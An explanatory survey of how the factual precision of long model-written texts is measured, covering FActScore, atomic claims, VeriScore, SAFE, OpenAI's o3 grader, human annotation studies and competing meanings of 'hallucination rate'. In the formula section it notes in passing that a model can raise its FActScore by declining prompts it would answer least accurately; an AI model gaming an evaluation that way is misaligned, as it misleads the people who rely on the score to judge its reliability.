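# Long-form factual precision of generated text across model generations

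## What factual precision measures

Factual precision is the share of factual statements in a generated text that evidence supports. A biography, a historical account or an explanation of a medical treatment written by a language model may contain dozens of such statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave the measure its present form in *FACTSCORE*, which scored model-written biographies against Wikipedia, and much of the later work uses or adapts their definition.

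Judging a text of this length as simply right or wrong gives a reader very little information. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Almost every biography would be judged wrong as a whole, whether it had a single wrong date or was entirely invented. Judging each sentence has the same problem on a smaller scale. Some researchers had added a label for partial support, but annotators may easily disagree about it. Others had failed any sentence with an unsupported piece, so a text that is two-thirds accurate and one that is one-tenth accurate can both score zero.

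### Atomic claims

The remedy is a smaller unit. An atomic claim (some papers write "atomic fact") is a short statement that carries one piece of information, so that a reader can check it by itself. Take an invented biography of an invented person:

> Marta Hollen was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1871. She studied in Uppsala and published a flora of the Lofoten islands in 1904. She died in Tromsø in 1938 and left her plant collection to the city's museum.

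Suppose the knowledge source, the material we check the claims against, is an encyclopedia article about Hollen. The three sentences split into ten claims.

| Claim | Encyclopedia article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hollen was Norwegian | agrees | supported |
| Hollen was a botanist | agrees | supported |
| Hollen was born in Bergen | agrees | supported |
| Hollen was born in 1871 | agrees | supported |
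| Hollen studied in Uppsala | agrees | supported |
| Hollen published a flora of the Lofoten islands | agrees | supported |
| The flora appeared in 1904 | gives 1907 | unsupported |
| Hollen died in Tromsø | agrees | supported |
| Hollen died in 1938 | agrees | supported |
| Hollen left her plant collection to the city's museum | no mention | unsupported |

The article supports eight of the ten claims in the biography, so the biography's factual precision is 80%. If a sentence counted as correct only when the article supported every claim in it, only the first sentence would count.

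How finely to split a text into claims is a matter of convention. The splitting instructions in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) call for self-contained sentences that use names instead of pronouns, with each repeated claim listed only once. Their example splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, with "politician" and "attorney" as separate claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses larger claims, each covering a single event or state together with the details that identify it. The founding of Nvidia by Jensen Huang in California in 1993 is therefore one claim, and it counts as supported only if every part of it is supported. By that rule, Hollen's biography contains about six claims, of which the article supports four, so the score for the same text drops from 80% to 67%.

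Song and colleagues use the larger unit because, outside biographies, many statements lose their meaning when split up. One example is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for clear cases of serious misconduct. They also skip content that nobody could verify, such as advice, fiction, opinion, or the comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape.

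### The formula and its assumptions

FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues defined, has two steps. The first scores one answer *y* against a knowledge source *C*:

f(y) = (number of atomic claims in y that C supports) ÷ (number of atomic claims in y)

The second scores a model *M* over a set of prompts:

FActScore(M) = mean of f(y) over the prompts that M answered

FActScore is a mean over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. If a model writes one answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 and another with 36 out of 40, its FActScore is the mean of 50% and 90%, or 70%. The pooled share of supported claims is 41 out of 50, or 82%. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of 230 financial questions for AI agents, reports pooled rates. FActScore excludes prompts that the model declined, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about the people it would describe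 least accurately.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims carry equal weight, and that statements in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they meet these conditions reasonably well. They consider the measure unsuitable for debatable claims or for sources that often contradict themselves.

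Whether a source supports a claim is beyond dispute when the claim gives a birth year, but much less so when it draws a lesson from an impeachment. Recent definitions still require indisputable support. *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a system for correcting long answers, counts a claim as supported only if at least one passage "undebatably" supports it.

Because all claims have equal weight, a mistake about Hollen's profession counts the same as one about the fate of her plant collection, although the first would mislead a reader far more. Equal weighting also lets overlapping claims distort the score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an automatic checker from 2024, extracted four claims from one phrase about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. A mistake about the museum's standing would make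 two claims false, while the claim that the house is a place would almost certainly be counted as correct.

Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself. Min and colleagues found a table that listed one debut-director award for the film *Kick*, while text elsewhere on Wikipedia listed several. The usual definition of recall, given below, also requires a consistent source, as *FactReasoner* (2025) points out.

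### Unsupported and false

A claim that the source does not support may still be true. Hollen may well have left her plants to the museum, and the article may omit it. Min and colleagues therefore define their score relative to a source that the reader trusts, and the same text can score differently against another source.

Claims classed as "unsupported" can far outnumber those shown to be false. Song and colleagues had three annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with up to ten top Google results per claim. The annotators found support for 176 claims (55%) and a contradiction for 9 (2.8%). They judged the other 135 inconclusive, nearly always because the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. The evidence therefore contradicted one in sixteen of the 144 claims without support. The annotators saw only titles, snippets and links, and a fuller search would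 presumably have settled more cases. But some claims were too vague for any search to settle, such as one about "a systematic review" that the text never identified. For their score, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class.

Other schemes distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. OpenAI's grading model marks each claim as true, false or unsure. *AgenticFinBench* uses automatic auditors that first check whether the agent's record of searches and calculations supports a claim, and then whether reliable evidence verifies or refutes it. A claim counts as hallucinated only if the record doesn't support it and the evidence refutes it. If missing support in the record were enough, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would be false alarms, because the second check found them to be true.

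### Errors per claim and errors per answer

The claim-level error rate is the share of checked claims that turn out false or unsupported, and a reader needs to know which of the two the figure means. The response-level error rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one error. A model can look good on one and poor on the other. If every claim had the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the rest, an answer with *n* claims would contain at least one error with probability

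1 − (1 − e)^n

If each answer contains 50 claims, 2% of claims are wrong, and errors are independent, about 64% of answers contain at least one error. With a claim-level error rate of 1%, about 39% of answers still do.

Some benchmarks report both the share of responses that contain at least one hallucinated claim and the share of all claims that are hallucinated. *AgenticFinBench* gives both rates for each agent's 230 responses.

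Treating claims as independent is a simplification. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that a claim is 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported as when it was supported, with higher ratios for larger models in the Qwen3 family. At low error rates, this barely changes the formula's result. With 2% errors and the strongest of these effects, the 64% becomes 63%. Uneven difficulty can matter far more. In the biographies that Min and colleagues scored, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. If a tenth of the questions hold half of the errors, the same average of 2% over 50 claims puts an error in about 48% of answers, so the formula is best read as a rough upper limit.

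The two rates may also count different errors. In its test on prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI counts both minor and major errors at the claim level, but at the response level it counts only answers with at least one major error. Readers therefore can't calculate either rate from the other, even if they know how many claims the answers contain.

### Recall and F1@K

Precision does not account for what an answer leaves out or how many claims it makes. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, high-precision biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. In their automatic evaluation, two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca wrote about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing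 the score together with the abstention rate and the average number of claims.

Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, write the ideal version as coverage of the full set of correct and relevant facts for a question, and then concede that for open-ended questions nobody can draw up that set. The common substitute is a count. F1@K, which came into use with SAFE in 2024, needs only the number *S* of supported claims, the number *N* of unsupported claims, and a number *K* of supported claims that a user would want from a good answer:

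precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall@K = the smaller of S ÷ K and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low when either is low. With K = 64, an answer with 20 supported claims and no false ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.31, which gives an F1@K of about 0.48. An answer with 60 supported claims and 10 false ones scores much higher, about 0.90, because its recall is 0.94 and its precision is still 0.86.

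That ranking depends on K. At K = 20, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one 0.92. Li and colleagues use K = 64 for LongFact, a set of model-written prompts that ask for long factual answers, and K = 32 for LongWiki, another long-answer test. For each kind of prompt, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested, so adding a model that makes more claims can raise K.

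A count also doesn't measure which facts an answer supplies. Any 64 supported claims give full recall at K = 64, however trivial they are. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses a measure closer to the ideal definition. Its method retrieves documents for the question, extracts a reference list of facts from them, and measures how much of the list the answer covers. This would detect the gap in Mary's biography if the retrieved documents mention her return to the succession.

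### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for the claim-level error rate of long answers. In tests with short answers the same words can name a different quantity. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions to each model with the instruction to answer only if confident, and defined the rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + declined)

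The figure measures how often the model guessed wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%; Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of all questions (81% of 61%) and Haiku on 22% (26% of 84%). Leaving partly correct answers aside, 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's. GPT-5 has the higher hallucination rate because it guesses more often. Reading these rates as claim-level error rates would wrongly suggest that Haiku's answers are about three times as reliable.

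A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it answers few questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the September 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

The meaning of "hallucination rate" can change within a single document. For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI lists a hallucination rate of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.55 for gpt-5-thinking. The two figures add up to 1 or less for every model in that table, which suggests that the rate there is the share of all questions the model answered wrongly.

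## Human annotation of biographies and open answers

Min and colleagues first applied FActScore by hand in a 2023 study, and their results are the historical baseline for later measurements. Their annotators checked biographies generated by OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which did not use a search engine, and by PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with one.

### The biography study

The subjects were 183 people from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, who each had a Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues sorted the candidates into 20 groups, by five levels of prominence and four world regions, and sampled evenly across the groups. They measured prominence by how often Wikipedia mentions a person or how often readers view the person's page, whichever number was larger. Sampling evenly probably gives obscure people far more weight than they have in users' questions.

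InstructGPT drafted a list of atomic claims for each biography, and annotators revised the drafts, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group then labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. These annotators were freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, and their work cost about $4 per biography. For a tenth of the data, two annotators labelled each biography. They agreed on 96% of the labels for biographies written by InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for PerplexityAI's.

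| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Share of prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Precision if an abstention counts as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

The last row shows how much abstention inflates a score. ChatGPT declined to write about one person in seven. If each abstention counts as a biography with no supported claims, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT shrinks from 16 points to 8. That penalty is harsh, since declining to describe an unknown person is better than inventing a biography. Under the milder assumption that ChatGPT would have answered the missing prompts with 16% precision, its level for the most obscure people, its average would have been about 52%. Abstention doesn't explain the whole lead. Even with abstentions included, ChatGPT gave roughly 17 supported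 claims per person, compared with 11 for InstructGPT.

Irrelevant claims lower the score because FActScore counts them in the total but never as supported. Some elaborate on an earlier error. One biography of Ylona Garcia named a television show in which she had not appeared, so the further claim that it was a television show was irrelevant. Others concern the wrong subject, as when a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained irrelevant sentences of this kind, compared with about 1% for the other two systems, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the prompt. Without irrelevant claims, precision would be about 49% for InstructGPT, 65% for ChatGPT and 85% for PerplexityAI. More than half of the claims that lowered PerplexityAI's score were irrelevant.

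### Obscure people

All three systems did worse on less prominent people. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16%, so its average of 58.3% would have been much higher if the sample had included more famous people. Precision also fell towards the end of the biographies.

Even with search, PerplexityAI was only half as precise about the least prominent people as about the most prominent, although it could in principle have copied everything from the right Wikipedia page. Earlier research on short questions had found that models with retrieval, which receive relevant documents along with the question, answer about equally well for rare and common subjects. These results may not carry over to biographies, because a biography needs many details about one person.

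### Errors by the system, the source and the annotators

To find out why a system with search still made so many errors, Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims.

| Reason for the "unsupported" label | Claims out of 30 |
|---|---|
| One sentence in Wikipedia contradicts a word, date or number | 10 |
| One sentence contradicts the claim less directly | 3 |
| The contradiction emerges only from the whole page | 7 |
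| The claim is subjective | 5 |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |

Many of the direct contradictions were small errors. PerplexityAI dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to 2023 instead of 2020, and changed a baseball player's "Pitcher of the Week" award to "Pitcher of the Year". Page-level contradictions are claims rejected because the relevant pages don't mention them. The annotators rejected the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because neither her page nor the film's page mentions it. The subjective claims often came from Wikipedia itself, as when PerplexityAI repeated a journalist's praise as fact.

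Four of the 30 labels trace back to Wikipedia or the annotators. In one case, the annotator missed that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because the information was on the newspaper's page, not his. With only 30 claims, the true share of such cases could be from about 5% to 30%.

Gaps in Wikipedia matter most for obscure people. Min and colleagues checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare subjects against the whole web and found that three were true, including one about a memoir Hibo Wardere had published. If a tenth of the rejected claims about the least prominent group were also true, ChatGPT's precision for that group would rise from 16% to about 24% at most.

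About 70% of disagreements between two annotators involved debatable cases. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, but the text shows that the metal detector, for which he is known, already existed. Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, which may not be enough to call him a producer. Another 21% of disagreements were due to plain mistakes.

### Open questions

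Several later projects had people check answers on a wider range of subjects. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) labelled 94 ChatGPT answers claim by claim. *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covered 847 ChatGPT answers on world knowledge, science, writing and recommendations, mathematics, and reasoning. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) asked specialists to judge answers to 2,177 questions from their own fields. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) labelled 800 answers from real conversations. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered the newest models, testing six systems that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

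| Set | Annotators | Agreement | Claims or sentences with errors | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Factcheck-Bench | ten students and academics, in pairs | discussion until consensus | 24% false, 5% undecided | 56% with a false claim |
| Chen and colleagues, FELM | six experts, two per answer | 91% | 18% | 33% |
| Malaviya and colleagues, ExpertQA | 484 specialists in 32 fields | mostly above 85% with the researchers, in two fields | almost half not "definitely correct" | – |
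| Ren and colleagues | three computing graduates | kappa 0.59 | – | 20% with a factual conflict |
| Chen and colleagues, FACTORY | 25 annotators | – | 10% to 40% without support, depending on the prompts | – |

These rates depend strongly on how the researchers chose the questions. Wang and colleagues wanted errors for testing automatic checkers, so they collected hallucinations that ChatGPT users had posted on Twitter, added examples of their own, and took further answers only if an automatic estimate put their precision below 20%. Errors appeared in 38 of the 39 answers from Twitter and the researchers' own examples, and in 8 of the 25 answers to open questions from a public collection. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of ChatGPT's ordinary accuracy.

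The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues count 61 of their 94 answers (65%) as containing factual errors, but the annotators found a false claim in only 53 (56%). The other eight contain claims that nobody could verify.

FELM draws partly on lists of known ChatGPT failures and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. In its world-knowledge portion, 46% of answers contain an error, although they average only three sentences. Ren and colleagues' sample is closer to everyday use because they drew conversations in proportion to topic frequency from a public log of a million chats, leaving out unsafe material, stories and code. They labelled 251 of the 800 answers (31%) as hallucinated, but only 157 (20%) conflicted with known facts. Most of the other hallucinated answers failed to address what the user had asked. The study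 appeared in 2025, but the conversations date from April to August 2023, so its figures describe models of that period.

### Agreement and evidence

A high rate of agreement between annotators can be partly due to chance. In FELM's world-knowledge answers, two annotators agreed on 81.5% of the segments, which are mostly single sentences. But 72% of those segments were correct, so two people who each flagged 28% of them at random would agree about 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These figures give a kappa of about 0.54, close to the 0.59 that Ren and colleagues report on a related version of the measure.

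Annotators agree much more when they have a verified reference answer. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared the answers of 17 models with such references, and kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Much of the disagreement over open answers therefore probably comes from finding and weighing the evidence.

Wang and colleagues used software to give annotators five web passages for each claim. These passages were enough to settle 439 of the 661 claims that needed checking. The annotators had to search for evidence on the other 222 themselves, and those included almost half of the false claims (76 of 159).

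After the manual search, 30 claims (5%) remained undecided, mostly about specialist subjects such as genetics or about private details such as a company's revenue. In the test by Song and colleagues, where annotators saw only search results, 42% were undecided. The two sets contain different claims, so search effort may explain only part of the gap.

Even specialists can be unsure whether a sentence is correct. Malaviya and colleagues recruited specialists with formal training and at least three years of work in their field, and asked them whether every word of a sentence was correct. The specialists rated just over half of the sentences "definitely correct". In many fields, more than 85% of sentences count as factually correct, but that figure apparently includes those rated "probably correct". The same judgements can therefore give a precision near 50% or above 85%, depending on whether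 "probably correct" counts as correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the specialists had too little time to be certain.

Abstention also affects comparisons of precision in this set, which covers Bing Chat and versions of GPT-4 with and without retrieval. GPT-4 declined 23% of questions when it had to answer from Google results, 38% when it had to answer from a smaller web archive, and none when it answered from memory. The specialists never saw the declined questions, which gave the retrieval systems an advantage.

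### Newer models

For FACTORY, Chen and colleagues drew 100 sentences at random from each model's answers to each set of prompts. Annotators corrected the automatically extracted claims and searched online for evidence, which took about 12 minutes per sentence. All six models had received 20 retrieved passages with each prompt.

Most of the models had a factual precision above 90% on LongFact and about 85% on the hard part of FactBench, a set filtered from existing collections of user prompts. Precision was about 75% on the researchers' own prompts and about 60% on the hardest 421 of those prompts.

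The fall to 60% is partly due to how the prompts were selected, because Chen and colleagues chose as the hardest prompts those on which some of the tested models had a precision of around 50%. The annotators found no support for the remaining 40% of claims, but some of those may be true. The scores are also too imprecise to rank models that score close together. If each sentence contained one claim, a measured precision of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Several claims per sentence would narrow the margin, but only somewhat, because claims from the same sentence tend to be right or wrong together.

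Still, the LongFact result shows that human annotators could confirm nearly everything that strong models of 2024 and 2025 wrote on easier prompts with retrieved passages to draw on. This result cannot be compared with the 2023 biographies to measure a trend, because the subjects, knowledge source and instructions were all different.

### Errors that annotators miss

Researchers judge automatic checkers against human labels, but in difficult subjects the labels themselves can be wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeepFact* with long research reports that AI agents had written in answer to specialists' questions. The specialists, who had PhD-level training and had published in the area, checked claims, among which the researchers had hidden some with known answers. For every true hidden claim, there were four with a realistic error that the researchers had inserted,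 such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification.

The specialists judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. They therefore missed between 24% of the inserted errors, if they got every true claim wrong, and 49%, if they got every true claim right. Labels from these annotators would overstate the precision of a report with many subtle errors. The result doesn't carry over to birth dates and film credits, because verifying a single claim in a research report can take hours.

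The same specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence submitted by AI agents. The agents checked the claims and, where they disagreed with the existing label, submitted evidence for a different one. The specialists then decided which side was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had reached 90.9%. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the labels in their benchmark open to revision, so anyone reporting a score has to name the version of the labels they used.

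In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators deferred to the model's answer significantly more often when the question was only near their speciality than when it was within it. Non-specialists also have difficulty, and Chen and colleagues turned to experts for FELM after crowd workers in their trials failed to produce good labels.

Human annotators can also be less accurate than software on ordinary factual text. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), people comparing pairs of long factual answers matched the reference verdict less often than AI annotators with checking tools. Time limits and fatigue are plausible causes. Earlier research also found that an assertive tone can distort people's sense of how many errors an answer contains. If two annotators overlook the same error, measuring their agreement won't reveal it.

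### Why there is no long series

Researchers can reuse human labels on a fixed sample of answers for years to test new checkers. Those labels do not transfer to a new model, because somebody has to check the new sentences it writes. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a set of 400 answers from prompts in five existing collections, including the FActScore biographies, Factcheck-Bench and ExpertQA, and the answers needed new labels. The answers average 465 words, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

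Wang and colleagues found that an annotator without special software needed more than four hours to annotate a 400-word answer. Their annotation tool, which relies on automatic drafts of the claims and evidence, cut the time to 15 to 30 minutes for answers of 50 to 150 words. Annotation for FACTORY took 12 minutes per sentence, so checking 100 sentences from each of six models took about 120 hours per set of prompts.

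Annotators can work faster, but this leaves them little time to research each claim. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of labelled claims, people labelled about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. Labelling the whole set by hand would still have taken about 100 hours, so OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled the full set, and people labelled only a sample for comparison.

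## How automatic checkers score an answer

An automatic checker replaces human annotators with language models and a search tool. It splits an answer into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense by itself, and drops claims that are irrelevant or impossible to check. It then looks for evidence on the remaining claims, judges them and adds up the verdicts. Checkers differ at every step, and some skip steps.

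Four checkers illustrate most of the design choices. Min and colleagues built an estimator that computes FActScore for biographies without annotators. Wei and colleagues published SAFE in 2024, which searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Song and colleagues built VeriScore. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on LongFact and on biographies by having its reasoning model o3 list the claims and check them by browsing the web.

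| Step | FActScore estimator | SAFE | VeriScore | o3 grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | sentence by sentence | sentence by sentence | sentence by sentence, with neighbouring sentences in view | whole answer at once |
| Rewrite | no | separate model call for each claim | during splitting | during splitting |
| Drop | almost nothing | claims irrelevant to the question | unverifiable content | fiction and irrelevant claims |
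| Evidence | five passages from the person's Wikipedia page | several Google searches per claim | one Google search per claim | browsing, with up to three searches per claim |
| Verdict | true or false | supported or not | supported or unsupported | true, false or unsure |

Take a longer version of one sentence from the Hollen biography:

> She studied in Uppsala and published a flora of the Lofoten islands in 1904, and it is still a delight to read.

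As before, the encyclopedia article confirms Uppsala and the flora but dates the flora to 1907. We assume a web search leads to the same article. Hollen is invented, so we inferred the results for this sentence from each checker's instructions rather than from a test.

### Splitting and rewriting

The FActScore estimator gives InstructGPT one sentence at a time, with worked examples and a request to break it into independent facts. The Hollen sentence would probably yield four claims:

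- She studied in Uppsala.
- She published a flora of the Lofoten islands.
- The flora appeared in 1904.
- The flora is still a delight to read.

InstructGPT's input doesn't include the previous sentence, so it can't replace a pronoun with the person's name. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, it extracted the claim that "his" film credits include *The Game*. This isn't a problem in FActScore, because the estimator checks every claim against the page of the person in the prompt.

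SAFE makes an extra model call for each claim to replace vague references, because a Google search for "She studied in Uppsala" would be useless. It makes another call to decide whether the claim is relevant. Song and colleagues estimate that 100 claims take 35 minutes with GPT-4 if the calls run one after another. The fixed instructions for these two calls alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims.

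VeriScore combines splitting and rewriting. Its model receives one marked sentence, up to three sentences before it, up to one after it, and the user's question if there is one. From the Hollen sentence, it should extract the claims that Marta Hollen studied in Uppsala and that Marta Hollen published a flora of the Lofoten islands in 1904.

In a comparison by Song and colleagues, three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. The setup favoured VeriScore somewhat, because they left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money and asked the raters to prefer lists of claims with little unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce.

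VeriScore can still make mistakes when it splits an answer into claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that mentioned sudden rainstorms among the challenges of crossing a rainforest. VeriScore turned this into the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and marked it unsupported. This mistake lowered the score of a reasonable answer.

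OpenAI's instructions guard against such mistakes. In the first step, o3 reads the whole answer and lists its claims in their original order. In the second, it receives the prompt, the full answer and the list of claims. o3 should not count an error if the evidence contradicts a claim as listed but not what the answer said.

A list of separate claims also loses the order of events. An account of how an everyday object reached its modern form can get every milestone right but put them in the wrong order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi et al., 2026) calls checkers that use such lists the dominant approach and criticises them for missing these errors. Its own benchmark, which measures completeness, adds a separate check for order.

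### Dropping claims

The FActScore estimator scores nearly every claim in an answer. Its code skips stock sentences that begin with words such as "Sure" or "Please", but it would still send the judge the claim that Hollen's flora is a delight to read. The estimator also lacks the human annotators' "irrelevant" label, but claims about the wrong person would presumably fail and lower the score, because they don't match the page.

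SAFE's relevance check is meant to stop a model from earning credit for true statements that are irrelevant to the question, such as a remark about the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower. Song and colleagues never saw a model do this in their experiments. When they ran SAFE on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant, so it wrongly removed about 6% of all claims. One of these was the construction date of Castello Maniace, a castle in Sicily, in an answer about beautiful castles. If the wrongly removed claims are as accurate as the rest, precision stays the same, but a recall measure based on the number of supported claims falls.

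VeriScore selects claims that outside sources could verify, whether or not they answer the question. It would leave out a remark that Hollen's flora is a delight to read, but keep a true and irrelevant remark about the Nile. The number of claims it keeps varies widely with the task. In answers by GPT-4, VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence when the model continued passages from non-fiction books, and 0.03 when it wrote stories.

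Under OpenAI's broad relevance rule, a claim counts as relevant if its subject appears in the prompt or is related to one that does. Under its instructions, o3 should focus on real-world facts and leave out fiction, so it would probably drop the delight as well.

When the tested model has no web access, it may write that it is "not finding" a topic or that no reliable information exists online. In this case, OpenAI also tells o3 to ignore these statements about the web, even if they are false. Otherwise, an admission of ignorance could count as a factual error.

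The FActScore software can detect whole refusals and leave them out of the average, but this option is off by default, according to the copy of its documentation and code on uithub. Its general-purpose detector counts an answer as a refusal if the answer begins with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more". It would miss refusals worded differently, so the documentation recommends that users write a detector for the model they are testing. If a refusal isn't detected, the software treats it as a biography and tries to extract facts from it.

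### Finding evidence

The FActScore estimator takes its evidence from a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. It divides the person's page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and selects the five that best match the claim. Min and colleagues compared three retrieval programs and found almost no difference between them.

A fixed copy of Wikipedia lets anyone repeat the check on the same evidence years later, without search fees. But the copy becomes outdated, and a fact that is missing from the page counts as an error. The program can also misjudge a claim because it selects the wrong passages from the right page. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that the program had misjudged with ChatGPT as the judge model, and for 70% of them the selected passages contained no direct evidence. Users can replace Wikipedia with another collection of documents, though preparing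 one the size of English Wikipedia takes about eight hours.

Google covers far more subjects than Wikipedia, but its results change over time and include irrelevant or misleading material. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE runs five searches per claim, which often return the same text, and reads only the short snippets that Google displays. In one case, repetitive and misleading snippets led SAFE to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. BAFE, the checker that paper introduces, avoided the mistake by searching once and reading the top five results more closely.

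VeriScore also searches only once, using the claim as the query, and checks it against the snippets of up to ten results. Song and colleagues asked annotators which of these results helped to settle a claim. The first result supported or contradicted the claim in 35.6% of cases, the sixth to ninth in 27% to 29%, and the tenth in 13.3%, so it is worth reading well past the first few results.

More searching does not settle every claim. Song and colleagues took 15 claims that their annotators had found inconclusive and opened the full web pages behind the snippets. This confirmed one claim, because a notice at the bottom of a page showed that Google maintains the software framework Angular. Two claims were too vague to check. For the other 12, further Google searches turned up only one weak contradiction. This small sample suggests that reading full pages would have settled few of the inconclusive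 claims.

Checkers can also decide how much to search as they go. In *FactBench* (2024), a model sees its previous queries and their results, then writes a new query to find what is still missing. FIRE, a checker from 2025, searches only until it is confident enough to give a verdict. Easy claims then need few searches, so most of the searches can go to difficult ones.

The o3 grader can also vary how many searches it runs, up to three per claim. OpenAI gives it ten claims at a time and lets it use one source for several of them. A single article could cover all the claims about Hollen's life, for instance, so a batch may need far fewer than thirty searches.

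### Judging the claims

The FActScore estimator gives the judge model the five passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". It compares the model's probabilities for the two words if they are available, and otherwise uses the model's written answer.

Min and colleagues recommend two versions. One uses ChatGPT as the judge. The other uses a small open model based on LLaMA 7B and adds a second test that hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well Wikipedia text predicts it. This version accepts a claim only if it passes both tests. The second test helps when the judge model's verdict rests on an assumption. For example, Wikipedia describes the architect Samuel Oboh as Canadian. The small model accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the second test rejected it.

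Min and colleagues also tried generating a question from each claim and comparing the answers, but this worked less well than the direct question. For the claim that Oboh is an architect, the model generated a question about his job and found the answer "vice president" in the passages. Both descriptions are correct, but they don't match, so this method would have rejected a true claim.

The same checker can run on different judge models. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the FActScore estimator with open models, and its scores correlated almost perfectly with the original ones. Researchers can keep using the same version of an open model, whereas a company may withdraw its older models. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then trained small open models to imitate them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5, so two papers that both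 report a VeriScore may have used very different judges.

VeriScore's single "unsupported" class also includes claims on which the sources disagree. Every claim therefore counts as either supported or unsupported, but the score does not distinguish claims that lack evidence from false ones.

In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the animals and the period, so VeriScore marked the claim unsupported. Song and colleagues searched extensively themselves and found no evidence for or against it.

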